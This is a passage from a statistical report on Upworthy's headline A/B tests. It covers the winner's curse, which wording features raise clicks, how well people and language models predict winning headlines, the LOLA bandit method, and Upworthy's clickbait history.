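The closest thing to a repeat test is the Upworthy case study in *TEA-Time*, though it compares groups of similar headlines rather than exact repeats. Parikh and colleagues wanted to learn how to apply an effect measured in one month to another. One step in their method also bears on the winner's curse. For each of two tests, they pooled all comparisons between the same two groups of headlines in the same month, then multiplied the pooled difference by whatever factor made it match the difference in that test alone.

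In the February 2014 test, one headline beat the other by 1.25 percentage points, about 1.88 times the pooled difference of about 0.66 points between similar headlines that month. In a January 2014 test, the gap was 0.82 points, about 12.4 times that month's pooled difference of less than 0.07 points. We would expect the single tests to show larger gaps if luck had inflated them, and the calendar month can't explain the discrepancy because each comparison stayed within one month. But the pooled comparisons used other headlines for other stories, and the two winning headlines may have been better than the rest of their groups. With only two tests, this is at most a hint that luck played a role.

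Even in a true retest, a headline's click rate can fall for reasons other than noise, such as a change in the audience. In the four-headline example, noise alone would lower the winner's click rate by about 10%, which is less than the typical monthly change of 15% in Parikh and colleagues' groups. A publisher that reruns only the winner a month later can't tell whether a drop comes from noise or from such a change.

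Rerunning all four headlines together can distinguish regression to the mean, which lowers the winner's click rate and raises the loser's, from a general drop in clicking, which lowers every rate. But the winner's lead might also shrink because readers' tastes have changed. An analyst can rule that out by randomly splitting each headline's original readers into two halves, picking the winner in one half and measuring its click rate in the other. Both halves cover the same dates, so any average fall between them is due to noise. The archive's totals are enough for this, since a computer can draw a random half of a headline's impressions and count the clicks among them.

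Upworthy's own follow-up tests are harder to interpret. According to Matias and colleagues, editors started them when they were dissatisfied with a result, so the packages they kept are not a representative sample of winners. A package that was tested again also faced new competitors. If those had better headlines, its lead could shrink even if its own click rate stayed the same.

### Why the top scorer is still the best choice

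When all the headlines have equally noisy scores, shrinkage doesn't change which one an editor should pick, because it leaves their order the same. Andrew Gelman, a statistician and one of Kohavi's co-authors, makes this point in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026). The editor's decision is fine, but the estimate of its value is too optimistic.

Berman and colleagues' *Valuing Winners* separates the overestimate of the winner's score from the loss caused by picking the wrong headline. In the four-headline example, the winner's score is 17.4% above average and its true rate is 6.1% above, an overestimate of 11.3 points. The truly best headline, which the editor may not have picked, has a true rate 10.3% above average, on average. The winner's score therefore exceeds even the best headline's true rate by 7.1 points, and the editor loses another 4.2 points by sometimes picking the wrong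 headline. Shrinkage can remove the 11.3-point overestimate, on average, but recovering the 4.2 points would take more readers or less noise.

To decide whether testing is worth its cost, a publisher might add up the winners' leads over a year. The random errors in those leads wouldn't cancel out, because picking the highest score in each test favors headlines that got lucky. Over a thousand tests like the one in the example, the measured gain would average 17%, but the real gain would average 6%. The publisher would overstate the benefit almost threefold, even if its editors had made the best possible choice in every test.

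When some scores are noisier than others, the top scorer may also be the wrong choice. Suppose one headline with the usual number of readers scores 20% above average, and another with a quarter as many readers scores 30% above. With a true spread of 10%, the first is expected to be 7% better than average and the second less than 4%. An editor who adds a late headline to a running test and compares raw click rates could easily make this mistake.

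## Which features of wording raise clicks, and by how much?

A single Upworthy test can show that one headline beat another but rarely why, because the two usually differ in several ways. Researchers have therefore pooled thousands of tests and looked for features that the better headlines share. They need that many because one word has a tiny effect. The best-known estimate is that each negative word raises clicks by 2.3%. A single test would need about 2.1 million impressions per arm to reliably detect an effect that small, nearly 600 times Upworthy's average.

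Most effects below are in clicks per 10,000 impressions, so that they can be compared. The baseline is 139 clicks per 10,000, from the average click-through rate of 1.39% that Robertson and colleagues found in the headline tests they kept.

### Negative and positive words

Robertson and colleagues counted emotional words with a standard dictionary called LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), which lists 620 positive words such as "love" and 744 negative ones such as "wrong". If a negation came shortly before a word, they moved it to the opposite list, so "not happy" counted as negative. They divided the counts by the headline's length and fitted this model:

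$$\text{logit}(\theta_{ij}) = \alpha + \alpha_i + \beta_1\,\text{Positive}_{ij} + \beta_2\,\text{Negative}_{ij} + \text{controls}$$

Here θ is the chance of a click on headline *j* in test *i*. The term αᵢ accounts for how interesting that test's story was, so the β coefficients depend mainly on differences between headlines for the same story. The controls are headline length, headline complexity and test date.

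The 12,448 tests, run on a site that branded itself as a positive outlet, contained 53,699 headlines, which drew 2.8 million clicks. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, or 3.2 clicks per 10,000. Each positive word lowered it by 1.0%, or 1.4 clicks per 10,000.

The estimate is less precise than it appears. The model treats unmeasured differences between headlines as chance variation in clicks, although many of them really do affect clicks. When the team let the effect of emotional words vary from test to test, the 99% interval for negative words became almost three times as wide, though it still excluded zero. The dictionary is also crude. It counted "kind" as a positive word in a headline containing "kind of important", and in a pilot study its scores correlated at only 0.30 with the average judgment of eight people. Errors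 like these usually make an effect look smaller than it is, so the true effect of a negative tone may be larger than 2.3%.

Negative emotions also differ in their effect on clicks. Robertson and colleagues predicted that words of anger, fear and sadness would all raise clicks. Using a second dictionary, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in sad words raised the odds of a click by 0.7%, while the same increase in fear words lowered them by 0.7%. Anger had no clear effect. The changes for sadness and fear each amount to about one click per 10,000 impressions. The team suggests that anger and fear may matter more for sharing a story, which other people can see, than for clicking on it.

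*Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* reports larger effects from 43,932 Upworthy headlines. Negativity raised the click rate by 4.3% (about 6 extra clicks per 10,000), language about group identity raised it by 5.9% (about 8), and the two together raised it by 9.9% (about 14).

### Pronouns, length and simple writing

Gligorić and colleagues looked only at which of two headlines won. They formed 24,333 pairs, each for one story with the same image in the same week. For each word category, such as "I" and "my", they recorded whether only the better headline used it, only the worse one did, or there was no difference. For length and readability, they recorded which headline was longer and which was easier to read. A logistic regression then gave each of these eleven features a coefficient β. If two headlines differ in only one feature, the headline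 that has it wins with probability

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta}}$$

Headlines with words like "I" and "my" had a 56% chance of winning (β = 0.24). The chance was 55% for "she", "his", "it" and similar pronouns, 54% for negative-emotion words, 53% for "a" or "an", and 52% for "they" and related words. Headlines with "we" or "us" won only 46% of the time. Positive words and "you" had no significant effect at the team's 1% threshold.

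These percentages don't measure how large each win was, but they can be roughly converted to clicks. Measured gaps between two average headlines have a standard deviation of about 50 clicks per 10,000, which combines about 40 from true differences and 29 from noise. If the gaps follow a normal curve, a headline that wins 56% of the time gets about 7 more clicks on average. The same calculation gives about 6 clicks for negative-emotion words. Robertson and colleagues found 3, which is reasonably close given how rough the conversion is.

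*Reading dies in complexity* (Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers, 2024) examines whether readers prefer simple writing, using Upworthy's tests and 7,371 tests that the Washington Post ran in 2021 and 2022. It scores each headline on an index that combines common words, readability, informal style and character count.

Simpler headlines drew slightly more clicks on both sites. Within a test, the correlation between the gap in simplicity and the gap in clicks was 0.055 at the Post and 0.022 at Upworthy. One extra point on the simplicity index raised Upworthy's click rates by about 0.2% in relative terms, or 0.3 clicks per 10,000. Shulman and colleagues also mention a rise from 2.0% to 2.1%, or 10 clicks per 10,000, but as an illustration of what a small change could mean for a site as large as the Post, not as an estimate of the effect.

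Shulman and colleagues probably underestimated the correlation between simple headlines and clicks on Upworthy. They kept 22,664 tests, while Robertson and colleagues discarded about 10,000 from nearly the same set because every arm had the same headline, so simplicity couldn't explain any difference in clicks. Even so, the evidence that simplicity helped on Upworthy is weak. Gligorić and colleagues found no effect of readability, and Robertson and colleagues found a small advantage for less complex headlines in their main model that was not significant in their more flexible one.

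A survey experiment found a much larger effect. Shulman and colleagues showed 524 people a set of headlines, including some they had written in either a simple or a complex version. People chose the simple versions 34.8% of the time and the complex ones 22.2% of the time. This deliberate contrast in wording was probably greater than in most real tests, where editors are not trying to write complicated headlines. The same experiment with professional writers, many of them journalists, found no preference for simple headlines.

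Longer headlines got more clicks on Upworthy in all three studies. In Robertson and colleagues' model, a one-standard-deviation increase in length raised clicks by about 4%, or 6 clicks per 10,000 impressions. The same increase in negative words had less than half that effect, although negativity got most of the attention. At the Post, length made no clear difference.

### When leaving things out backfires

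Upworthy was famous for "curiosity gap" headlines, which withhold part of the story so that people click to find out. Earlier research left it unclear whether this works. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) lists nine lab and field results comparing such headlines with plain summaries. Three favored the summaries, two favored the curiosity headlines, and four were inconclusive or mixed.

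The researchers suspected that the answer depends on how much a headline already gives away. In psychology experiments, people are most curious about a trivia answer when they are about half sure of it. Someone who knows almost nothing about a subject may not care, and someone who knows nearly everything has little left to learn.

To test this on headlines, Aubin Le Quéré and Matias measured how concrete each headline was, rather than labeling it as clickbait or not. They used ratings of how easily people can perceive what a word refers to. "Tomato" scores 5, "sound" 3.7 and "idea" 1.62. Names of people, places and organizations automatically get 5, and a headline's concreteness is the average over its words. These scores correlated at 0.61 with ratings from 176 people, which is good for such a simple method. The method couldn't score about 17% of headlines, often because they contained slang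 or words Upworthy had made up, such as "Wond-tacular".

They then compared headlines that shared an image, in 8,977 tests. Their model makes the effect of concreteness depend on the average concreteness of all the headlines in the test:

$$\text{effect} = 0.168 - 0.058 \times \text{average concreteness of the test}$$

The effect is the change in the log-odds of a click when a headline becomes two standard deviations more concrete. It is zero when the headlines in a test have an average concreteness of about 2.9. In the vaguest test, where the average was 2.06, the model predicts that more concrete wording raises the click rate from 0.86% to 0.91%, or 5 more clicks per 10,000. Among the most concrete headlines, it predicts a fall from 1.17% to 1.06%, or 11 fewer clicks per 10,000. In the average test, which scored 3.08, more concrete wording lowers the rate by only about one click per 10,000.

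More concrete wording significantly raised clicks in the vaguest 8.7% of tests and lowered them in the most concrete 50.9%. Upworthy's headlines were therefore more often too specific than too vague for getting clicks. This fits Gligorić and colleagues' finding on pronouns, since replacing a name with "she" makes a headline less concrete. But a name can also be the main reason people click, as Yoko Ono's probably was in the fracking test.

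Banerjee and Urminsky (2025), in *The Language That Drives Engagement*, tested a much wider range of ideas from psychology and industry advice. They used text-analysis tools to measure cognitive, motivational, emotional and grammatical features, checked the measures against human judgment, and tested which features changed click rates. The features affected clicks overall, but earlier research and advice did not always predict whether a feature would help or hurt.

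This is not very surprising, because earlier research often supported opposite predictions, and an editor can't decide what to write from a theory that allows for both. In a 2021 draft, Banerjee and Urminsky describe evidence that people prefer writing that is easy to process, but also that difficult writing can make a subject seem important. Missing information can make people curious, but an ambiguous message can seem less credible.

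### How small a word effect is beside a good test

The next table compares some of these averages with gaps from two individual tests that Ye and colleagues report. The conversions are approximate, especially for pronouns.

| Difference between headlines for one story | Clicks per 10,000 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One more negative word | +3 | Robertson and colleagues |
| One more positive word | −1 | Robertson and colleagues |
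| One standard deviation longer | +6 | Robertson and colleagues |
| Uses "I" or "my" | +7 | Gligorić and colleagues |
| Uses "we" or "us" | −5 | Gligorić and colleagues |
| More concrete, in an average test | −1 | Aubin Le Quéré and Matias |
| One point higher on the simplicity index | +0.3 | Shulman and colleagues |
| Yoko Ono headline instead of the water-supply headline | +68 | Ye and colleagues |
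| Cartoon headline instead of the older-brother headline | +188 | Ye and colleagues |

The last two rows are striking examples, and the differences they show are partly due to luck. The typical true difference between two headlines, about 40 clicks per 10,000, is a fairer comparison. One negative word adds less than a tenth of that. Even with all eleven of their features, Gligorić and colleagues' model picked the better headline in only 54.4% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

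The average effects of wording features seem to be small at least partly because the same feature can raise clicks on one story and lower them on another. Robertson and colleagues found that the effect of negative words differed by topic and was strongest for government and the economy. In Aubin Le Quéré and Matias's model, more concrete wording has an average effect of around 1%, but the effect varies between tests with a standard deviation of roughly 37%. That spread is probably too large, because most tests have only a few headlines, and when the more concrete one wins because it is funnier, the model attributes the win to concreteness.

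### Why the evidence is weaker for a word than for a headline

When random assignment works and the image is the same, a clear difference in clicks supports a causal claim about the headline as a whole. Comparing headlines of different stories gives much weaker evidence, because the stories differ too. A story about a massacre will have more negative words than one about a puppy, and it will also attract different readers. *Correlational estimates of language effects are biased and directionally unpredictable* compares correlations across stories with randomized tests, using 7,797 Upworthy tests and 153,787 tests from 398 news outlets. The correlations were wrong in inconsistent directions, so researchers can't correct them by a fixed amount.

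But the experiments randomized whole headlines, not individual words, and an editor who adds a negative word usually changes other things too. Robertson and colleagues give an example of two headlines for the same story. One asked readers to imagine that someone raped them at work and their boss tried to silence them, and it had a click rate of 0.92%. The other asked readers who support the troops to give them 12 minutes, and it got 0.21%. The dictionary finds one negative word in the first headline and one positive word in the second. By the averages above, those two words would account for fewer than 5 clicks per 10,000, but the gap was 71. Unlike the second headline, the first also told readers what the story was about.

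Pooling thousands of tests averages out differences between headlines that are unrelated to negative words, but not differences that regularly accompany those words. If headlines with "wrong" or "awful" also tend to reveal that somebody did something outrageous, the regression's estimate for negative words will include the effect of that information.

Gligorić and colleagues argue that their coefficients can still be read as causal because their eleven features are only weakly correlated with one another (from −0.13 to 0.12). These weak correlations are a good reason to think that the effect of "I" is not the effect of length or of negative words. But they do little to rule out the influence of features that nobody measured, such as a joke, a celebrity or a surprising fact.

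Editors also decided which drafts to test. If they tested a gloomy headline only when it was unusually good, gloomy headlines would get more clicks for reasons other than gloom. Nobody knows whether they did this, but it is plausible at a site that wanted to be uplifting.

For these reasons, *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* attributes the effect of question headlines to the whole headline, including whatever else came with the question, rather than to the question form alone. The finding that concreteness helps in vague tests and hurts in concrete ones also relies partly on comparing different stories. Readers were randomly assigned to headlines within a test, but stories were not randomly assigned to have vague or concrete sets of headlines.

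A cleaner experiment would change only one word of a headline. Gligorić and colleagues recommend this as a next step, but warn that inserting or deleting words can make a headline sound unnatural. Such an experiment would also need the millions of readers per arm calculated above, or a very large number of smaller tests.

### What preregistration and the held-back data add

Robertson's and Gligorić's teams had to decide which dictionary to use, what to control for and which tests to drop before they received the confirmatory part of the archive, so they couldn't choose the version of the analysis that gave the best result.

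Gligorić and colleagues found four features with significant effects at the 1% level in their exploratory data, which had 5,048 pairs. All four held up in the new data, and three more became significant with nearly five times as many pairs. However, four of the team's eleven predictions about individual features failed. Robertson and colleagues did not expect the negative effect they found for fear words, but they could have presented it as expected if they had looked at all the data first.

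The protection was weaker for two other teams. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias registered their plan before the final analysis, but they had helped create the archive and already had all of its data. Shulman and colleagues also preregistered their analyses, but the Upworthy data were probably public by then. Readers have to trust that neither team had tried its analysis on the confirmatory tests first.

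Preregistration stops researchers from fitting their hypotheses to noise. It doesn't fix a bad dictionary or separate a word's effect from the effects of the words around it. A confounded effect will usually appear again in the held-back data because the same editors wrote those headlines. These studies also share most of their headline tests, so two papers that find an effect of negative words in the Upworthy archive provide much less evidence than two that find it at different publishers.

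### Do other publishers' readers react the same way?

Upworthy was known for clickbait, and its readers from 2013 to 2015 were mostly American, though no reliable demographic data exist. Random assignment ensures a fair comparison among those readers, but the results may not hold for other audiences because Upworthy's readers weren't a representative sample.

The best evidence from other publishers concerns negative words, and it does not support a general rule about them. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* covers more than 150,000 randomized headline tests on 398 news platforms. Negative language had no effect on average, and with this many tests, a lack of data is probably not the reason. The effect varied greatly between platforms, and neither their content nor their structure explained why.

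The paper's explanation is that people come to different sites for different reasons. In five experiments with 8,369 participants, negative language could make a headline more appealing to people who wanted enjoyment. People who wanted credible information tended to see it as an attempt to manipulate them, which put them off. If this is right, Upworthy's readers clicked on negative headlines partly because they wanted entertainment. But the experiments set people's goals artificially, and nobody has measured what Upworthy's readers wanted, so this is a reasonable guess at best.

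Simple writing has better support outside Upworthy, because Shulman and colleagues found a small advantage at the Washington Post as well. The sizes of the two effects are hard to compare because the Post's software sent more readers to whichever headline was leading, which can distort measured click rates, and stopped a test after 20 minutes if no winner had emerged.

The effect of headline length carries over less well from one site to another. Longer headlines got more clicks at Upworthy but made no clear difference at the Post, and Gligorić and colleagues note that their result on length also differs from an analysis of tests that Chartbeat ran for other publishers. Nobody has published a comparable analysis of concreteness at another site. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias say that the readers they studied may have had an unusual taste for vague headlines, in which case vagueness would start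 to backfire at a different point elsewhere. Editors at other publications could use these findings to decide what to test, but it would be a mistake to add negative words or remove names without testing those changes on their own readers.

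## Can people or models predict which headline will win?

The eleven features that Gligorić and colleagues used did little better than guessing, but counting words is a crude way to judge a headline. A person or a language model reads the whole sentence, including the jokes and the names, and might do much better. If so, publishers could choose headlines without testing them on readers. This also matters for tuning language models, because a program that predicts clicks does the same job as a reward model. Its accuracy shows how much one can learn about readers from data like Upworthy's.

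### People did no better than chance

Ye and colleagues showed university students 20 pairs of headlines each and asked which one in each pair they found more attractive. They scored only pairs whose click rates had differed at the 5% significance level. Guessing would give 50%; the 202 students in the first survey chose the headline with more clicks 45.2% of the time, and the 339 in the second did so 51.6% of the time. Students who read the news every day did no better than those who never read it.

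Mistaken winners can't explain this. By the earlier estimate, at most about 7,200 of the 39,158 significant pairs were flukes, and in about half of those the better headline would still have won by chance. A perfect judge would therefore have scored at least 90%.

Ye and colleagues report that neither result differs significantly from 50%. The first, 45.2%, is still a little odd, because with thousands of independent answers the standard error would be about one point and the result would be clearly worse than guessing. The second survey removed the option "Both headlines seem equally good" and added attention checks, which may explain its different result.

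The students were also not Upworthy's readers, and they reported their own preferences rather than predicting what others would click. So the surveys don't show that an experienced editor would do as badly. But Upworthy's editors had discarded the drafts they thought weak before testing the rest, which probably removed the differences that a person can easily see.

### What the models of 2024 could do

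Ye and colleagues then gave the task to language models. They used 70% of the headline tests for training and kept 20% for scoring. They counted an answer as correct if it named the headline with the highest recorded click rate.

| Method | Correct winner |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.0% |
| GPT-3.5, prompts only | 30–34% |
| GPT-4, prompt without examples | 37.9% |
| GPT-4, prompt with two examples | 40.0% |
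| Linear model on OpenAI embeddings | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 46.9% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 48.8% |

Prompting means describing the task to the model and asking for the catchiest headline. Adding examples of past winners to the prompt barely helped GPT-4, and examples deliberately labeled with the wrong winner worked about as well as correct ones. The examples may have clarified the task, but GPT-4 evidently learned little from them about what readers click on.

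The other methods learned from the click data. An embedding turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The linear model multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results to predict a click rate, and picks the headline with the highest prediction. Fine-tuning changes the language model itself. For Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, the team trained only 1.7 million added parameters, about 0.02% of the total.

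More complicated models often did worse, which is a sign of overfitting, or fitting accidents of the training data that don't recur in new tests. When the team replaced the 256-number embeddings with 3,072-number ones, the linear model's accuracy fell from 46.3% to 43.1%. Keeping the shorter embeddings but replacing the linear model with a neural network lowered accuracy from 46.3% to 44.4%. The team didn't try the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama because it expected more overfitting. Training on 70% of all the tests instead of 20% raised accuracy only from 44% to 46%.

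### An unusually easy test set

The 33% accuracy given for guessing looks too high. About 86% of the 17,681 headline tests had four or more headlines, and guessing across all the tests would be right only about 25% of the time.

The explanation seems to lie in how the team filtered the test set. Upworthy sometimes tested the same headline twice, so Ye and colleagues deleted tests that repeated headlines from the training data. That left 3,263 tests with 12,039 headlines, or 3.7 per test instead of the usual 4.4. Deleting whole tests can't alone explain the drop, because the roughly 270 missing tests would have had to average more than 12 headlines each. Perhaps the team also removed individual repeated headlines from the tests it kept, which would leave fewer wrong answers to choose from.

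The embedding model that had scored 46.3% got only 40% to 41% when the team repeated the analysis on five other random splits. If guessing scores 25% on those splits, the model's advantage over guessing was similar, at about 15 points compared with 13 on the original test set. But 40% better describes how often it would pick the winner of an ordinary Upworthy test.

### Why even a perfect judge would miss many winners

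Chance often makes a weaker headline win an experiment, and a judge who picked the best one is then marked wrong. This limits the score any predictor can reach.

For two headlines, the limit has a simple formula. If the true click rates and the noise again follow normal curves with standard deviations τ and σ, the truly better headline wins the test with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\tau}{\sigma}$$

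For more headlines, there is no formula this short, but one can compute the answer numerically. The table assumes that noise is 13.6% of the click rate, as in an average Upworthy arm.

| True spread of click rates | Perfect judge's score, two headlines | Perfect judge's score, four headlines |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (all equally good) | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 70% | 51% |
| 20% | 81% | 68% |

A spread of 20% fits the archive as a whole. At that spread, a perfect judge would name the recorded winner of a four-headline test about two times in three. The true limit is probably lower, because the differences between headlines have heavy tails and many tests are close to a tie. For a two-headline test, the limit is 74% under the invented heavy-tailed mixture from earlier, compared with 83% under a normal curve with the same overall spread.

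The 40% that models reached on ordinary tests is therefore better than it looks, since the highest possible score is somewhere between 50% and 70%. By the same normal-curve arithmetic, a predictor that finds the winner among four headlines 40% of the time would choose correctly in about 62% of pairs. If the true spread is 20%, its predictions account for about a fifth of the real variation between headlines for the same story, which is modest but far more than one would infer from the students' answers.

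Noise also makes training harder, because the model learns from the same unreliable click rates. Random errors mostly average out over thousands of tests, so they slow learning more than they bias it. This may be one reason extra data helped so little.

Winning headlines are hard to predict outside Upworthy too. In *Anticipating Attention*, Hagar, Diakopoulos and DeWilde trained a model on hundreds of thousands of headline tests from hundreds of publishers, and it did only modestly better than the baseline. They also estimated an upper bound on how well any prediction based on content could do, and concluded that factors outside the content play an important role.

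### Results with newer models

The highest recent score on Upworthy tests comes from Maiorano, who asked models to act as a typical American reader of news on social media in 2014. Each model rated each headline 30 times on how likely it was to click, and Maiorano averaged the ratings. GPT-4.1 picked the winner 61.7% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 54.8%. Guessing would be right about 30% of the time on a similar but larger set of tests.

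These figures aren't comparable with the 40% above, because Maiorano chose 190 tests in which the winner had beaten every rival by a significant margin, and clear winners are easier to spot. The selection also removes most of the mistaken labels, so a perfect judge would score close to 100% on these tests. GPT-4.1 missed 38% of the winners, and mistaken labels probably caused few of those misses.

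Maiorano also tried a panel of ten invented readers with different ages, genders and habits. The panel did much worse, at 42.0% with GPT-4.1 and 39.1% with Gemini, and the experiment doesn't show why. Maiorano has a commercial interest in tools that simulate readers, but this result doesn't favor them.

It is unclear how much a stronger model would help. In smaller runs of 100 tests each, Maiorano compared three Gemini models as generic readers. Excluding ties, Gemini 2.5 Flash put about 61% of headline pairs in the right order, and the newer 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash each got about 70% right. No published study appears to have tried the strongest models of late 2026 on these tests. Anyone who does will have to check that the models haven't memorized the published results.

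*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, Marini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent proposes hypotheses about what makes a text succeed and another tests them statistically. On a benchmark task about headline engagement, access to these hypotheses raised GPT-4o's score from 68.2% to 70%. On headlines that differed from the training data, it raised the score from 64.9% to 66.5%. Including three worked examples in the prompt slightly lowered the score. The task appears to be a choice between two answers, for which guessing would give 50%.

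Some uses require a model to predict the size of an effect as well as its direction. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* reports both for its 417 tests of question headlines. The question headlines drew about 12 fewer clicks per 10,000 impressions than the alternatives. GPT-4o-mini correctly predicted a loss, but its estimate of 4.5 clicks was only 39% of the actual size.

The team then calibrated the predictions, using other tests to learn how the model's guesses relate to real click rates. The best estimate after calibration was a loss of about 8 clicks. The remaining gap is small enough to be chance, but the estimate is still a third too low, and the method requires human test results.

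*Preference-based learning for news headline recommendation* (Bouras, Durand and Khoury, 2025) reports much higher accuracy on a different task. The researchers trained a model on 3,305 Facebook posts by *Le Soleil*, a French-language newspaper in Canada. The model picked the post with more clicks in 84.5% of pairs, and in 85.1% when they translated the headlines into English. But the two headlines in a pair belonged to different stories, so the model could do well by learning which subjects are popular. The researchers also sorted posts into bands, such as 100 to 1,000 clicks and 1,000 to 5,000 clicks, and paired only posts from different bands. They did not randomly assign readers to posts. An editor choosing among headlines for one story can't expect accuracy close to 85%.

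The evidence suggests that models pick the winning headline in roughly 60% to 70% of pairs in that editor's task. Their predictions are useful but can't replace a test.

### LOLA: a prediction that live readers can correct

Ye and colleagues designed LOLA (LLM-Assisted Online Learning Algorithm), which combines a model's predictions with clicks from real readers. It treats each prediction as if it were data from earlier readers. If the model predicts a click rate of 1.5%, LOLA starts that headline with 1,000 imaginary impressions and 15 imaginary clicks. If the first 1,000 real impressions then bring only 10 clicks, the estimate falls to 25 clicks out of 2,000, or 1.25%. The prediction affects the estimate less as real impressions accumulate.

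The second part of LOLA decides which headline to show next. It builds on a *bandit*, a type of algorithm that moves readers toward the better-performing arms while a test is still running. A common version gives each headline its measured click rate plus a bonus for uncertainty, then shows the headline with the highest total:

$$U_1 = \frac{c}{n} + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n}}$$

Here *c* and *n* are the headline's real clicks and impressions, *t* is the number of impressions so far in the whole test, and α sets the size of the bonus. A headline that few readers have seen gets a large bonus, so the algorithm doesn't drop it just because the first few didn't click.

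LOLA also calculates a second score that includes the imaginary readers. If *p* is the predicted click rate and *m* the number of imaginary impressions, this score is

$$U_2 = \frac{c + pm}{n+m} + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n+m}}$$

LOLA gives each headline the lower of its two scores. Early in a test, the lower score is usually *U*₂, because the bonus in *U*₁ is still very large. Later, *U*₁ protects against a prediction that was much too high, which would otherwise keep a bad headline in use for a long time. The team chose 1,000 imaginary impressions by trying several values on separate data, and 1,800 worked almost as well.

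Ye and colleagues compared LOLA with three alternatives in a simulation. The first, a plain test, divided 20% of readers equally among the headlines and then showed the winner to the rest. The second was a bandit that used no predictions. The third showed every reader the headline that the fine-tuned Llama model ranked highest. The table gives LOLA's gain in total clicks over each alternative.

| Impressions available per headline | Gain over plain test | Gain over bandit | Gain over model alone |
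|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.7% | 7.0% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.2% | 5.0% |

With very few readers, nearly all of LOLA's advantage comes from the model's prediction, and using the model alone works as well. As more readers arrive, the real clicks become more informative, and the model alone falls behind. At 1,000 impressions per headline, the model alone and the plain test earned practically the same number of clicks. The plain test had used about 200 impressions per headline to choose its winner, so the prediction was roughly as useful as a test of that size. Upworthy's real tests had about 3,600 impressions per headline, which made them far more informative than this plain test.

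The simulation also treated each headline's recorded click rate as its true rate. Some of the recorded differences between headlines were noise. A model can't predict that noise from the text, but the simulated readers' clicks reproduced it. This probably made learning from traffic look better, compared with relying on the model, than it would be in practice. The team did not run LOLA on a live site, where click rates can change during a test.

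LOLA helps less if the publisher only wants to identify a good headline and doesn't mind losing clicks during the test. Ye and colleagues tested a version designed for that purpose, counting a result as a success if every headline selected was within half a percentage point of the best. This version succeeded 2.4 percentage points more often than a plain test and used 1.5% fewer impressions.

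## Did testing push headlines toward clickbait, and what did clicks leave out?

So far, this report has called a headline better if it got more clicks. Other media organizations complained that judging headlines this way was spoiling them, and Upworthy became the standard example of clickbait, headlines that draw clicks by withholding or exaggerating what a story says. The complaint holds only if testing changed how publishers write and the extra clicks did readers little good. There is less evidence for either claim than Upworthy's reputation suggests.

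### Upworthy's rise and fall

Upworthy grew from 2.8 million visitors in December 2012 to 70 million a year later, according to Digiday's *The rise of the Upworthy-clone economy*, and many of them came from Facebook. In November 2013, its articles drew 17 million likes, comments and shares on Facebook. The Huffington Post drew 27 million, but Technology.ie reports that it published 18,060 articles that month and Upworthy only 225. Upworthy therefore averaged about 75,600 reactions per article, and The Huffington Post about 1,500.

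Other publishers soon copied the style. ViralNova, a site with three staff members, claimed 66 million visitors in December 2013. FaithIt, which used Upworthy-style headlines for partly religious material, reached 21 million people in January 2014. CNN wrote such headlines to draw readers from Twitter, and the Washington Post started a blog on a similar model.

Upworthy's traffic was already falling by then. KPBS's *Upworthy Was One Of The Hottest Sites Ever* (2017) gives the company's figures: 87 million monthly visitors at the peak, 68 million in December 2013, 49 million in January 2014 and about 20 million by November 2014.

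The dates don't fit very well with the usual explanation that Upworthy lost visitors because Facebook punished it for its headlines. Upworthy had lost 44% of its visitors by January 2014, but Facebook didn't announce a change aimed at clickbait until that August, when El-Arini and Tang (2014), in *News Feed FYI*, explained that it would start to consider whether people who clicked a link came straight back. An earlier change, announced in Facebook's *Helping You Find More News to Talk About* (2013) that December, was meant to favor high-quality articles over meme photos. However, *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust and Learning* (2019) dates the use of reading time to November 2013, so Facebook may have used it before announcing it.

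In Business Insider's *Facebook Changed How The News Feed Works*, Upworthy's co-founder Peter Koechley gave another explanation. He called November "a huge crazy spike of a month" and said the company had expected lower traffic afterwards. Such regression to the mean probably explains part of the early drop, but it can hardly explain the further fall of more than half over the next ten months.

Business Insider also noted that the similar sites Elite Daily and Distractify had peaked in November and declined in December, while BuzzFeed had not. That would suggest Facebook was responsible, but Digiday reported that Distractify had 16 million visitors in November and 46 million in December. Both outlets cite the measurement firm Quantcast, so at least one must be wrong about Distractify.

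Meanwhile, Upworthy was moving away from clicks as its main measure. In February 2014 it adopted "attention minutes", an estimate of how long people spent with a page. According to Nieman Lab's *You won’t believe Upworthy’s new way of measuring audience engagement* (2014), the company had decided to build this measure the previous fall, so that decision came before most of the traffic loss. Its headline tests still recorded only clicks through April 2015, when the archive ends.

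In March 2015, Koechley told a conference in London, "We sort of unleashed a monster. Sorry for that," and promised to say goodbye to clickbait, according to Business Insider. Koechley showed a video about Alzheimer's disease as an example of the new approach. Upworthy's headline for it began "I Was Totally Lost For 70 Seconds" and did not mention Alzheimer's.

Upworthy then hired writers and turned to original stories and video. In *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed*, Peysakhovich and Hendrix (2016) admitted that publishers still relied on clickbait two years after Facebook's first fix. Facebook staff had labeled tens of thousands of headlines as clickbait because they withheld essential information or exaggerated the story. A program identified phrases typical of these headlines, much as a spam filter does, and Facebook lowered the ranking of sites that used them consistently. Bilton (2017)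 reports that Facebook acted against the same two kinds of headline again the next year.

### How a small advantage can change a style

Testing can make published headlines more like clickbait simply by selecting among the drafts writers produce. Writers may also learn from past winners, publishers may imitate one another, and social platforms may show some headlines to far more people than others. These causes can operate together, but selection among drafts, unlike the others, doesn't build up over time.

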